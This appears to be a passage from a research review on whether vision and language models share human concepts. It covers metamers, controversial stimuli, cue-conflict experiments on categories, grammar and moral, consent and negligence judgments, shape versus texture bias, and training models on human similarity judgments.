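Researchers can also search for images that two models classify differently, which Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) called controversial stimuli. An algorithm changes an image until model A confidently gives one answer and model B confidently gives another. One simple goal is to maximize the smaller of two probabilities, P_A("cat") and P_B("dog"), so that the search can't succeed by raising only one of them. People then label the image, and at least one of the models must fail to predict their answer.

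In the earlier example, one system uses only shape and the other uses only texture. They agree on all four ordinary stimuli, where the cues match. A search for controversial stimuli would find an item with shape 1 and texture 4, even if nobody had thought to vary shape and texture.

In Golan and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, the models that best predicted people's judgments had learned how the images are distributed as well as how to label them, but no model predicted the judgments fully. An older, related method, maximum differentiation competition, builds pairs of stimuli on which rival models of perception disagree as much as possible, as Kamao, Ono and colleagues explain in *MAME* (2025).

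Controversial stimuli require far fewer human trials than error consistency, because every image can distinguish between the models, whereas good models agree on most ordinary images. But their results depend on which models are compared. A model can do best just because the others are worse, and if all the models share a flaw, the search does not select for images that expose it.

### The model or the synthesis method

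Many images can match a photograph's activations at a late stage of a model, and a search that starts from noise may tend to find the noisy ones. Metamers might therefore be unrecognizable partly because of how the search works. Feather and colleagues tested this by changing the optimization procedure. The metamers looked somewhat different, but people still recognized few of them.

If a network discarded only what people discard when they recognize objects, people would recognize every one of its metamers, however researchers had found them. Even one unrecognizable metamer is therefore evidence that the network discards something people use. Finding a recognizable metamer is much weaker evidence that the two agree, because every set of matches includes at least one recognizable image, the original photograph.

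In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the quirks of individual networks by matching several at once. Their algorithm adjusts the image to suit one network for a few steps, then moves on to the next. With groups of CNNs, this produced late-stage metamers that look fairly natural. Other networks recognized late-stage images 42% of the time on average, with wide variation, whereas the rate in earlier experiments was usually below 20%. Groups of ordinary vision transformers did not produce recognizable late-stage images. The 42% measures how well the images transfer between networks, and no experiment with human participants confirmed that people find them easier to recognize.

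An image made to match several networks at once must keep all the information that any of them preserves. People may recognize it because each network discards different information and the others restore it, even if no single network has a human-like representation. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, found that matching several networks of related design still leaves some differences. They fitted 80 networks from 15 families to predict activity in two areas of the human visual cortex, then made images that preserved the predictions of every network in one family. On a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs, the average error was 0.09 within the family and 0.41 for other families.

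In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that preserve the response of one output unit in a network, such as the one for "cup", while moving the image's representation at an earlier stage as far as possible from that of a reference image. An image generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps and varies the lists whose pictures best meet both goals. The search doesn't need the network's gradients, so it could also work with biological neurons. The resulting images are not strictly metamers, because the rest of the network's activity can change, and in one test even the chosen unit's response fell by about a third.

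Twenty-five people sorted these images into 12 categories. They recognized images made for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 more often than images made for a standard one. Recognition for the adversarially trained network was best when the search changed the pixels as much as possible and got worse when it changed deeper stages, whereas deeper changes made the standard network's images more recognizable. Tausani and colleagues present the method as a complement to metamers, not as a way to make them more recognizable. Their generator was trained on natural images and pulls the search toward natural-looking results, so the generator, as well as the network, may help make an image recognizable.

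The synthesis method affects how natural the images look, but it doesn't account for the differences between networks. Tausani and colleagues used the same generator and search for both ResNet-50s, and people still found one network's images easier. Synthetic images are most reliable when used to compare networks with the method held fixed.

Unrecognizable metamers show that a late stage of the network fails to separate cats from certain images that look like noise. They don't reveal the network's whole concept of a cat, because such images don't occur in ordinary photographs and the network may still use human-like evidence to classify real cats. People might also have strange metamers, but researchers can't run gradient descent on a human brain to find them.

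Kamao and colleagues used participants' responses to search for human metamers. Their program alters a photograph along several directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A participant tries to distinguish the result from the original, and the program uses each answer to choose the next image. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than to changes in its late ones, which suggests that the early features match human vision less well. Feather and colleagues found the largest mismatch at late stages, but their participants named objects rather than looking for any difference in appearance. Kamao and colleagues also searched only along directions taken from the network, so they would miss human metamers that lie in other directions.

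## Conflicts between the features of concepts described in words

Concepts such as "church", "consent" and "blame" depend on facts that a picture can't show, like why someone built an object or what a person knew before acting. Experimenters can create cue conflicts for these concepts by describing a case in words and changing one fact at a time, rather than by putting an elephant's skin on a picture of a cat.

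### Objects, plants and animals

In *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts*, Hampton, Storms and colleagues (2009) described hybrids of two similar categories. For artifacts (things people make), they varied appearance, original function and current function. A building might look just like a church, although its builders meant it as an exhibition hall and people now use it only to display art. For living things, they varied appearance (including behavior, taste or smell), inner biology and offspring. A creature might look and act like a crab but have eyes with a structure found only in lobsters.

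Each item has eight versions because each of three cues can match or contradict a category. In Belgium, 320 students answered yes or no to whether each artifact belonged to a named category, and 375 did the same for living things.

These cues have no physical unit, so Hampton and colleagues derived one from the share of "yes" answers. They assumed that people say "yes" when an item seems similar enough to the category, and that their judgments of similarity vary along a Gaussian curve. Then

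P("yes") = Φ(z)

where z is how far the average judgment lies above the cutoff for "yes", in standard deviations. A z of 0 means that 50% say "yes", and a z of 1 means 84%. A cue's weight is how far z falls when that cue switches from matching the category to matching its rival.

| Cue | Average weight (z) | Weight when both other cues match | Weight when neither other cue matches |
|---|---|---|---|
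| Artifacts: current function | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.70 |
| Artifacts: original function | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Artifacts: appearance | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Living things: offspring | 1.42 | 1.74 | 0.68 |
| Living things: appearance | 1.13 | 1.42 | 0.41 |
| Living things: inner biology | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

For artifacts, current function had about twice the weight of original function and four times the weight of appearance. This counts against the theory that the maker's intention alone determines what kind of thing an artifact is. For living things, all three cues had a substantial effect.

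The weights depend on how the features were worded, so they apply to these descriptions and not to function or biology in general. In an earlier version of the experiment, current function dominated so strongly that appearance had no statistically clear effect. Hampton and colleagues therefore weakened current function by describing the present use as only occasional, and strengthened original function by adding that the object had once served its intended purpose. Inner biology was also described by a single detail, whereas appearance covered everything visible.

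The cues also combined differently in the two domains. For artifacts, their effects roughly added up, so losing the current function mattered about as much whether or not the other cues matched. For living things, a mismatch in appearance lowered z by 1.42 when everything else matched but by only 0.41 when nothing else did. Hampton and colleagues suggest that people expect a hidden cause, such as genes, to produce an organism's appearance, biology and offspring. The first mismatch would then make people doubt that the cause is present, so later mismatches would matter less.

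Half the participants judged each item against one category and half against its rival. When a creature's or plant's offspring contradicted the other two cues, the shares of participants who accepted the item in each category added up to 81%. When an artifact's original function contradicted the other two cues, they added up to 109%. People may therefore see a cross between a rabbit and a squirrel as neither animal, but a tie worn as a scarf as both a tie and a scarf. Making people and models choose one of the two categories would hide this difference.

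### Who does what in a sentence

Grammar also provides cues. In "the eraser chases the pig", word order suggests that the eraser is the actor, but only the pig is alive. In "the erasers chases the pig", the pig is also the only noun that agrees with the verb. MacWhinney, Bates and Kliegl (1984), in *Cue Validity and Sentence Interpretation in English, German, and Italian*, played 81 sentences like these to each of 68 adults and asked who the actor was. They varied word order, agreement, animacy (whether each noun named a living thing) and stress.

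English speakers relied overwhelmingly on word order. They chose the first noun when the verb was between the nouns, and the second noun when the verb came first or last. Italian speakers relied mainly on agreement, and German speakers relied on agreement and animacy.

MacWhinney and colleagues explain these differences by cue validity, which has two parts. Applicability is how often a cue is available when a listener needs it. Reliability here means how often a cue that is present points to the right answer, not the precision of an estimate. For example, the German article "der" is available as a cue to the subject in about 25% of clauses with a subject and an object, but it is only about 65% reliable because it has other grammatical uses. The pronoun "er" ("he") is 100% reliable.

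The theory doesn't specify how to combine the two parts. In an earlier simulation of language learning, MacWhinney raised a cue's strength by 0.1 after each correct use and lowered it by 0.2 after each error. Under that rule, a cue gains strength only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time, so "der" alone wouldn't gain strength no matter how common it was.

Cue validity predicts the main differences between the languages. English word order nearly always identifies the actor, while English verbs change form very little. Italian allows every order of subject, verb and object, and in one study its speakers left out up to 70% of subjects in informal conversation. However, Italian verb endings help identify the subject. German normally marks the subject through articles and pronouns, but the researchers used feminine nouns, whose article is the same for subject and object, so German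 speakers had to rely on other cues.

All three groups presumably had the same concept of an actor, yet they used different evidence to identify the actor. Different cue weights therefore don't always mean different concepts. A fair test should compare a model with speakers of the language used in the test.

### A mop made of plastic bags

Musker and Pavlick (2023), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, ran an early test of this kind on language models. They reused stories that Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman had written for a 2004 experiment with people. In the basic story, Jane attaches a bundle of thick cloth to a stick so that she can wipe up water, and John later uses it on a spill. Each altered version changes one fact:

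- History: the object came together by accident.
- Goal: John grabs it absentmindedly while looking for food.
- Structure: the bundle consists of plastic bags.
- Action: John presses the bare end of the stick against the water.

The questions were whether it is appropriate to call the object a mop, whether the story illustrates a mop's function, and whether John probably wiped up the spill. Other stories involved a pencil and a whistle. In the theory behind the experiment, structure and action directly determine whether the object works, while history and goal matter mostly by affecting structure and action. Changing the structure should therefore lower the ratings more than changing the history, and changing the action should lower them more than changing the goal.

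People's ratings largely followed this pattern, and GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with theirs. Both gave structure the most weight when naming the object. GPT-3's correlation with people was only 0.67, or 0.81 when it answered yes or no instead of using a scale. In the yes-or-no version, it gave action more weight than structure when naming objects. GPT-3 didn't weigh the relevant facts as people do when judging a case, even though it could state them. It had answered 13 of 15 direct questions about the three objects correctly, and had stated that a mop made of unabsorbent material wouldn't work.

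These models are now several generations old. Musker and Pavlick also caution that GPT-4's success on a test designed for people doesn't show that it processes the stories as people do.

### Small rewordings with large effects

Moral judgments are a harder case because the relevant facts can differ by a single word. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth et al., 2025) took 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and changed a few words in each so that the meaning changed substantially. The 374 human participants each rated either the original or the reworded set on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The study also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained further on human answers from psychology experiments.

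| Scenario | People, original | People, reworded | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |

Across all the scenarios, rewording changed people's average ratings by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. The models' correlations with people were 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios and 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones.

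The high correlations on the original scenarios were not strong evidence of shared moral concepts. People's average rating was below −1.9 for 14 of those scenarios and at least 2.4 for the other 16. A rater who gave every bad deed one score and every good deed another would have a correlation of 0.99 with people. Similarity scores for the photographs of dogs and cars had the same problem.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond more to a text's similarity to their training data than to its meaning. The beard and prisoner examples fit this explanation, because changing one word reverses the meaning but hardly changes GPT-4o-mini's rating. But some reworded scenarios are very strange, such as helping a neighbor "paint his dog", and people disagreed more about the reworded scenarios than about the originals. The prompts also included rated examples, as in an earlier study's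 procedure, and these may have influenced the models' answers. All four models are old as of December 2026, so the results don't show how current models would respond.

### Consent and negligence

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated legal experiments in which one fact changes between versions of a story. In one of these experiments, designed by Roseanna Sommers, a customer buys an item only to earn reward points and plans to give the item away. The clerk lies about what the item is in one version, passing off a camera as a bicycle, and lies about the points in the other.

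People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer (6.31 versus 5.46 on a seven-point scale), but they also thought the customer had consented more in that case (4.72 versus 3.68). This is a paradox for the standard legal view, in which a lie that matters to the buyer undermines consent.

Arbel gave the stories to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each to answer as various fictional people. On average, the models rated the lie about points as more important (6.41, compared with 5.00) but as leaving more consent intact (2.42, compared with 2.08). On each question, seven of the eight models' ratings differed in the same direction as people's. But the difference in consent ratings was only about a third as large as in people, and the models gave much lower consent ratings overall.

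A second experiment, first run by Christopher Jaeger, varied two cues to negligence in stories about someone who had failed to take a precaution before an accident. Either 90% or 10% of people normally took the precaution, and it was either cheap or expensive relative to the harm it could prevent. On a 21-point scale of negligence, common practice shifted people's ratings by 4.98 points and cost shifted them by 1.11. For seven models, the shifts were 9.71 and 4.41. Like people, the models gave common practice more weight than cost, although legal textbooks emphasize cost.

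The ratio between the two shifts was about 4.5 to 1 for people and 2.2 to 1 for the models. But the human estimate for cost is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.56. At the upper end of that range, the human ratio would be 1.9 to 1, so the experiment doesn't establish that people and models weigh the cues differently. The models' ratio also depended on the prompt, falling to 1.3 to 1 when they answered without playing a fictional person.

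### The same verdict for different reasons

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models' ratings of a physician's character and motives with published ratings from two groups of people. The physician learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The table shows how the ratings changed on a six-point scale when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human figures come from the smaller group, which had 125 people.

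| Rating | Change in people | Range of changes in the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Desire to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Desire to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both rated the physician's character higher for reporting the fraud. But every model also inferred a stronger desire to help others, while people did not. People inferred more hostility from the decision than the models did.

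A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's even when its verdict differs. Llama 3.1 8B's average character ratings for the physician's four choices correlated 0.92 with people's, although the model rated staying silent and going to the newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08). With only four averages to compare, one mismatch can have little effect on the correlation.

People who saw more hostility in the physician also judged the physician's character more harshly, but this link was weaker in four of the five models. Some links may look weaker than they are because the models so often gave the highest possible rating. The link is not a cue weight, because the researchers varied what the physician did but not why, and collected the ratings of motive and character together. A cue-conflict version would state the motive, for instance by having the physician report the fraud to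 hurt a rival, and measure how far the character rating falls.

### From stated facts to internal states

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) did state such facts, and also examined the internal workings of some of the models. Their stories vary five factors that psychological theories link to responsibility and blame: whether a person acted intentionally, acted freely, could foresee the outcome, could prevent it, and had a duty to prevent it. In one story, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers but chooses their building, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The model rates each person's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high.

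Of the 32 models tested, Grok 4.3 agreed most with the human answers, at 58%. Those answers came from two psychology experts, and the researchers kept only the questions that both experts answered the same way. The score therefore measures agreement with two specialists on relatively clear cases, not with people in general.

The researchers then trained probes on the internal states of five small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the larger ones, the probes identified intention and duty with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But a model may contain information without using it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could identify the color of each square with an error rate of 1.7%. The probe could in principle have learned the rules itself and worked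 out the board from a record of the moves, without the model representing the board. Researchers can test this by editing the internal state and checking whether the model's next move changes accordingly.

Yu and colleagues made similar edits. If h is a model's internal state just before it gives its rating, and v is the direction in which the probe's evidence for a factor increases, the edited state is

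h′ = h + αv or h′ = h − αv

where α sets the size of the edit. They first removed from v the part that it shared with the other factors' probes. Adding "duty" should then raise blame, and subtracting it should lower blame. An edit passed the test if it moved the rating in the predicted direction on significantly more than half of the questions. It also had to do so relative to edits in a random direction and in a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

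The edits worked best 60% of the way through the network, where 33 of 50 combinations of model, factor and type of judgment passed. Intention and duty passed in all five models for both responsibility and blame, while the ability to prevent the outcome rarely passed. This is good evidence that these models use representations of intention and duty when they assign blame, but it doesn't show that they give them the same weight as people do. Llama 3.1 8B passed the tests for both factors but agreed with the experts on only 33% of questions about blame, so it probably combined the factors differently from the experts.

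### Models may have read the studies

Musker and Pavlick's stories dated from 2004, and Arbel used experiments from law review articles published in 2020 and 2021. A model trained on those studies could give human-like answers because it had learned the results, even if it didn't share people's concept of a mop or of consent.

Arbel tried to reduce this problem by running every condition in a separate session and comparing the average answers. A model then can't adjust one answer to fit another, and the comparison doesn't require its ratings to match people's exactly. But a model that recognized the story about the camera and the bicycle could still recall that people see less consent in that case. The models' ratings are evidence against simple copying, because a model that repeated the published averages would have rated consent at about 4 or 5, not 2.

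Exposure to the original studies should usually make a model's answers look more human, so it explains agreement with people more easily than disagreement. For example, the models attributed different motives to the whistleblower than people did, even though the human ratings were already public. GPT-3 also failed on the mop stories, although the original article was 16 years old when OpenAI introduced the model.

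New items are a better safeguard. Agreement fell when Schröder and colleagues reworded the moral scenarios, as expected if the models had memorized the originals. But the rewording changed the scenarios' meaning as well as making them unfamiliar, so either change could have lowered agreement. Rewording the scenarios without changing their meaning would help separate the two effects. The researchers had already put the original scenarios into a common format, and correlations were still near-perfect, but most of the words stayed the same.

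### Measuring weights without a physical unit

Even with new items, ratings lack the precision of perceptual measurements. Ernst and Banks could express perceived height in millimeters, but consent and blame have no such unit. Researchers also can't calculate a cue's ideal weight, because these judgments have no agreed correct answer against which to measure the cue's error.

Rating scales are also a problem because a 6 from a model may not mean the same as a 6 from a person. Models also tend to use the ends of a scale. When the models in Arbel's study answered without playing a fictional person, they rated the importance of the lie about points at the maximum of 7 about 73% of the time, which hides the effect of any cue that should raise the ratings further.

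Hampton and colleagues' z units don't rely on rating scales, but they depend on how much people disagree. Repeated answers from one model vary for a different reason, usually random sampling from its answer probabilities, so a shift of 1 z unit in people is not equivalent to the same shift in a model. If a model always answers "yes", z is infinite.

Ratios between cues are easier to compare because the unit cancels out. In Hampton and colleagues' experiment, current function had about 2.1 times the weight of original function (1.89 / 0.91). A model with a ratio of 0.5 would instead give original function twice the weight of current function. The model and the human participants would have to judge the same descriptions, since stronger wording changes the ratio.

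Some verbal cues do have natural units. An experimenter could extend the negligence study by varying the cost of a precaution in dollars and the percentage of people who take it. Suppose people find it equally negligent to skip a $50 precaution that 40% take and a $500 precaution that 60% take. For them, an extra $450 offsets a rise of 20 percentage points in how many people take the precaution. If a model needs a rise of 35 points to offset the same $450, it gives cost more weight relative to common practice than people do. This comparison works even if the model's ratings are all higher than people's, because it depends only on which cases receive equal ratings.

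Researchers can compare cues that have no units by setting one cue against several others. In Hampton and colleagues' data, 59% of people accepted an artifact as a member of a category when only its current function matched, and 41% accepted it when only its appearance and original function matched. Current function thus outweighed the other two cues together. For living things, 30% of people accepted one when only its offspring matched, compared with 51% when only its appearance and inner biology matched.

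## Where agreement between people and models comes from

A model that has read a psychology experiment can reproduce its results without sharing the participants' concepts, and other kinds of agreement can also be misleading. Suppose a network and a person both name objects mainly by shape. Shape may be the best guide to what an object is, so any capable learner would come to favor it. Or the network may have acquired the preference from labels and captions that people wrote, from an engineer's decision to blur the training images, or from direct training on human judgments. Only the first explanation supports the strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which the abstraction comes from the world.

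Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one source of agreement and checking whether the agreement remains. The influence of human labels is the hardest to separate from that of the world, because people may have chosen their categories to fit real divisions. If a network matches people only when it is trained on human labels, the result therefore provides little support for the hypothesis, but doesn't refute it.

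### The dispute over texture bias

Alignment researchers have argued on internet forums about what the texture bias of CNNs means for the hypothesis. One side counts it as evidence against convergence, since a network that recognizes cats by their fur has learned a different abstraction from people. The other side blames the training data. People live in a moving, three-dimensional world, where an animal's shape and movement matter more than the pattern of its fur. Image classifiers learn from still photographs, which standard training often crops so tightly that only the texture is left. A third position is that asking for the "real" cause is confused, because what a network learns depends on both its data and its inductive biases (its built-in tendencies to prefer some solutions over others).

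Experimenters can still hold the network fixed and change the images. Before doing this, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) checked whether CNNs have trouble learning shape. The researchers trained networks of two CNN designs on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Some networks had to name the large letter (the shape), and others the small one (the texture). Both designs learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it from fewer pictures. The design of CNNs therefore doesn't force them to use texture.

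The way training photographs are cropped affects how often a network chooses shape over texture. Standard training uses a random crop of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. When Hermann and colleagues used the center of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% and AlexNet's from 28.2% to 37.5%. Both networks still chose texture most of the time. Making several changes to ResNet-50's training, one after another and keeping the earlier ones, produced larger gains.

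| Change to training | Shape bias | Conflict images named by shape | Conflict images named by texture | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Distort colors | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Add blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Add noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Keep at least 64% of the image in each crop | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
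| Alter more of the images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Train three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

By the end, the network named the shape more than three times as often as before, so its shape bias rose only partly because it ignored texture. That bias was still far below the 96% found in people, and the network had lost 5.5 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

The same study helps separate the effect of image alterations from that of human labels. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 37.0% after training with SimCLR, a method that uses no labels and teaches a network to match altered copies of the same photograph. A comparable network trained with labels scored 21.9%, while one trained with both labels and SimCLR's image alterations scored 40.4%. The alterations therefore account for the improvement, and labels made little difference.

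### Training on an infant's view of the world

If unnatural images cause texture bias, more natural ones should reduce it. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues simulated how sight develops from birth to age 25. The training images were at first blurry, nearly gray and missing their fainter patterns. They then became sharper, more colorful and higher in contrast, on a schedule based on measurements of children's vision.

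A ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million ordinary photographs had a shape bias of 34%. With the simulated development, the version that favored shape most reached 90%. Another version reached 70% and classified ordinary photographs slightly better than the standard network (65.0% versus 63.0%). In a separate comparison, contrast development alone produced a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for sharpness development alone. Lu and colleagues explain that strong contrasts mostly mark an object's overall structure, while weak ones mostly carry texture. A network that saw the same range of image qualities in random order chose shape less often than one that saw them in developmental order.

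The preference for shape partly carried over to a different test, in which the elements of a scene form a hidden shape that people recognize easily. The standard ResNet-50 identified 9% of these shapes, a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images 14%, and the best network with simulated development 36%. Training on stylized images produces a high shape bias on conflict images, so shape bias alone didn't predict whether a network could recognize a shape made of scattered parts.

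These results mostly support those who blame the training data. However, Lu and colleagues tried many settings for the speed and strength of the simulated development and chose some of them partly for their high shape bias, so the human result indirectly influenced the training. The chosen settings also raised the shape bias of eight other network designs without further adjustment, so the effect isn't just a product of the search. Neither this study nor the one by Hermann and colleagues trained networks on video, so they didn't test the forum prediction that video would favor shape.

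*Abstractions are not Natural* points out that if a system with a black-and-white camera lacks a concept of blue, this probably doesn't count against the hypothesis, because the camera explains it. But defenders of the hypothesis who blame a mismatch between a network and a person on differences in input must also accept that similar input can explain a match. Natural abstractions should at least appear under the conditions that most observers of the world face, without anyone adjusting those conditions until the result looks human.

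*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an experiment by Fort and colleagues that comes closer to this standard. Tiny changes to a picture of an apple can make an ordinary classifier label it a toaster, although a person still sees an apple. Fort and colleagues gave a classifier several copies of each image at different resolutions and required its answers to agree across them. Fooling this classifier took changes that also make sense to people, such as adding a dark outline to a cloud so that its white areas look like snow on a mountain. The essay concludes that human-like visual concepts depend on the architecture. But a defender of natural abstractions could answer that objects keep their identity when seen from farther away, so any observer that moves around would need the same constraint.

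### Learning when shape is not the best cue

The previous experiments changed the networks' visual input and compared the networks with people who had learned outside the experiment. In *Feature Blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) instead had people and CNNs learn the same new categories. Shape and another feature both helped to identify an object's category, and in some conditions the other feature was more reliable. If shape indicates the right category for 80% of the objects and a colored patch does so for all of them, a learner with no prior expectations should come to rely on the patch.

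People mostly kept relying on shape and overlooked many of the other features, even when those features predicted the category better. They tended to learn only one of several useful features, and they failed to learn the categories when the objects had no informative shape or other global feature. The CNNs preferred features other than shape and relied on them more as they became more predictive. Even a network that had first learned to favor shape did this when the researchers then kept its convolutional layers fixed. *Hiding a Plane with a Pixel* (2020), an earlier paper by Malhotra, Evans and Bowers, had found that a CNN would classify photographs by a single pixel if that pixel predicted the category.

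A network can therefore have a human-like shape bias for a different reason than people do. Its preference reflects the statistics of its training images and fades when those statistics change, whereas people's preference persists. A network and a person who agree about the cat with elephant skin may still disagree about a new kind of object.

The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that the weights people give to cues are the natural ones. A natural abstraction keeps the information that matters for prediction, and in this artificial world the networks did that better than people. Plausibly, people's preference for shape is suited to the wider world, where shape has been a reliable guide for their whole lives, and a short experiment gives them little reason to abandon it. The experiment can't show whether they learned this preference or were born with it.

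### Eight categories instead of a thousand

If human labels cause the agreement, removing most of the information in the labels should reduce it. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks on labels much less detailed than ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They ran the ImageNet photographs through an existing network and found the direction along which its representations varied most. Splitting the photographs at the median along this direction produced two classes. Adding a second direction produced four, and a third produced eight. They then trained new networks to predict only these classes. A label from eight classes carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten bits for a label from 1,000 classes.

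Networks trained on as few as eight classes had representations at least as similar to activity in the higher visual areas of people and macaques as those of the 1,000-class networks. They also matched human similarity judgments better than any other model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3 (a large network trained on images without labels). Even when trained on 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the total, networks with coarse labels matched the judgments better than a 1,000-class network trained on all of them.

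Not every set of coarse classes worked. When Mehta and Bonner divided the photographs by raw pixel values, the networks trained on those classes resembled the brain less than an untrained network did. The classes have to capture something about the objects. In the main experiments, that information came from CLIP, which learned from human captions, and from an AlexNet trained on the 1,000 human labels. Another set of eight classes came from three distinctions known to organize the human visual system: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. These classes also worked well, but they build in knowledge about people.

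Classes derived from DINOv3 produced similar trends, which is the best evidence that human labels aren't necessary. But people still chose what to photograph and how to frame it. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that AI systems converge on the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments and theories", rather than on reality itself. Removing the labels leaves much of that filter in place.

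The measure may also favor coarse training, because agreement on broad categories can outweigh agreement within them, as with the photographs of dogs and cars. Mehta and Bonner checked each object separately and found that the eight-class network did better for 82% of them. This check doesn't rule out the problem, because the score for a gorilla, for example, still included its distance from every vehicle and vegetable.

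### Pictures and symbols

People and models might also agree because they receive the same kind of input. Bai, Lei and colleagues tested this in *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) with memory tasks, such as judging whether two objects shown at different times belong to the same category. Some networks received photographs that an existing image network had processed. Others received a list of symbols for each object's category, identity, position, rotation and size. Twenty people did each of 12 tasks, and the researchers correlated people's success on individual trials with the networks' success.

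The correlation with people was 0.199 higher on average for networks that received photographs than for networks that received symbols, and it was higher in all 18 task conditions. The networks that received symbols were more accurate by the end of training, so the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. Adding noise to the symbols, to imitate the difficulty of seeing, lowered the correlation with people to zero.

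Bai and colleagues then took the memory component of a network trained on symbols, froze it, and retrained only the layers before and after it on photographs. The correlation with people was 0.446, almost the same as the 0.452 of a network trained on photographs throughout. In the reverse experiment, a memory component trained on photographs but given symbols reached only 0.138. The human-like errors therefore came mainly from the input. Symbols for two similar cars are as different as symbols for a car and a face, so symbols give a network no basis for confusing the cars more often.

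The memory component's behavior is more relevant to convergence. After the swap to photographs, its internal activity over time was at least as similar to that of networks trained on photographs as those networks were to one another. So training on symbols and training on photographs produced memory components that worked in much the same way. This is some evidence that the tasks themselves favor a particular computation, though it comes only from networks of one design, not from people.

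"Natural input" includes whatever the image network had learned beforehand. When the image network was untrained and had random weights, the models barely learned the tasks, and their correlation with people was close to zero. Captions weren't essential, since DINOv3, which is trained without them, gave the most human-like results overall. Shared input produces some agreement but not full agreement, since even the best models accounted for only 64% of the consistency among people.

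### Training on human judgments

Agreement is weakest as evidence when researchers have trained a model to agree. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model to match human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out. Given a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people choose the starfish. Most vision models chose the cat because they relied on background color and texture, according to *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), an account of the same research at Google DeepMind.

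The existing human judgments covered too few images to retrain a large model directly, so the researchers worked in three steps. They first fitted a simple transformation to the output of a pretrained network:

x′ = Wx + b

where x is the network's representation of an image, and W and b are adjusted so that the similarities between transformed representations predict human choices. A penalty on W kept the transformation from changing the original representation too much. This "teacher" then judged a large number of new triplets of ImageNet photographs. Finally, other networks, the "students", learned to reproduce the teacher's judgments.

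The students learned probabilities and not just the teacher's final choices. If the teacher's similarity scores are 2 for fox and cat, 1 for fox and starfish, and 0 for cat and starfish, the probability that fox and cat are the closest pair is

e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 67%

and the other two pairs get 24% and 9%. A student that chose the starfish with complete certainty would still have something to learn.

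To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgments from 473 people. On triplets from broadly different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After the training, they agreed 66% to 69% of the time. On these triplets, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and how long people took to answer also rose, from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

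This improvement is not evidence for natural abstractions, because the networks were trained to match human judgments. Training on the same judgments also made the networks' representations more similar to one another, as expected, and a researcher who compared only the trained networks could mistake this for spontaneous convergence. The scores before this training are more informative. Some capable vision networks matched human judgments about broad categories little better than chance, which is evidence against convergence by default.

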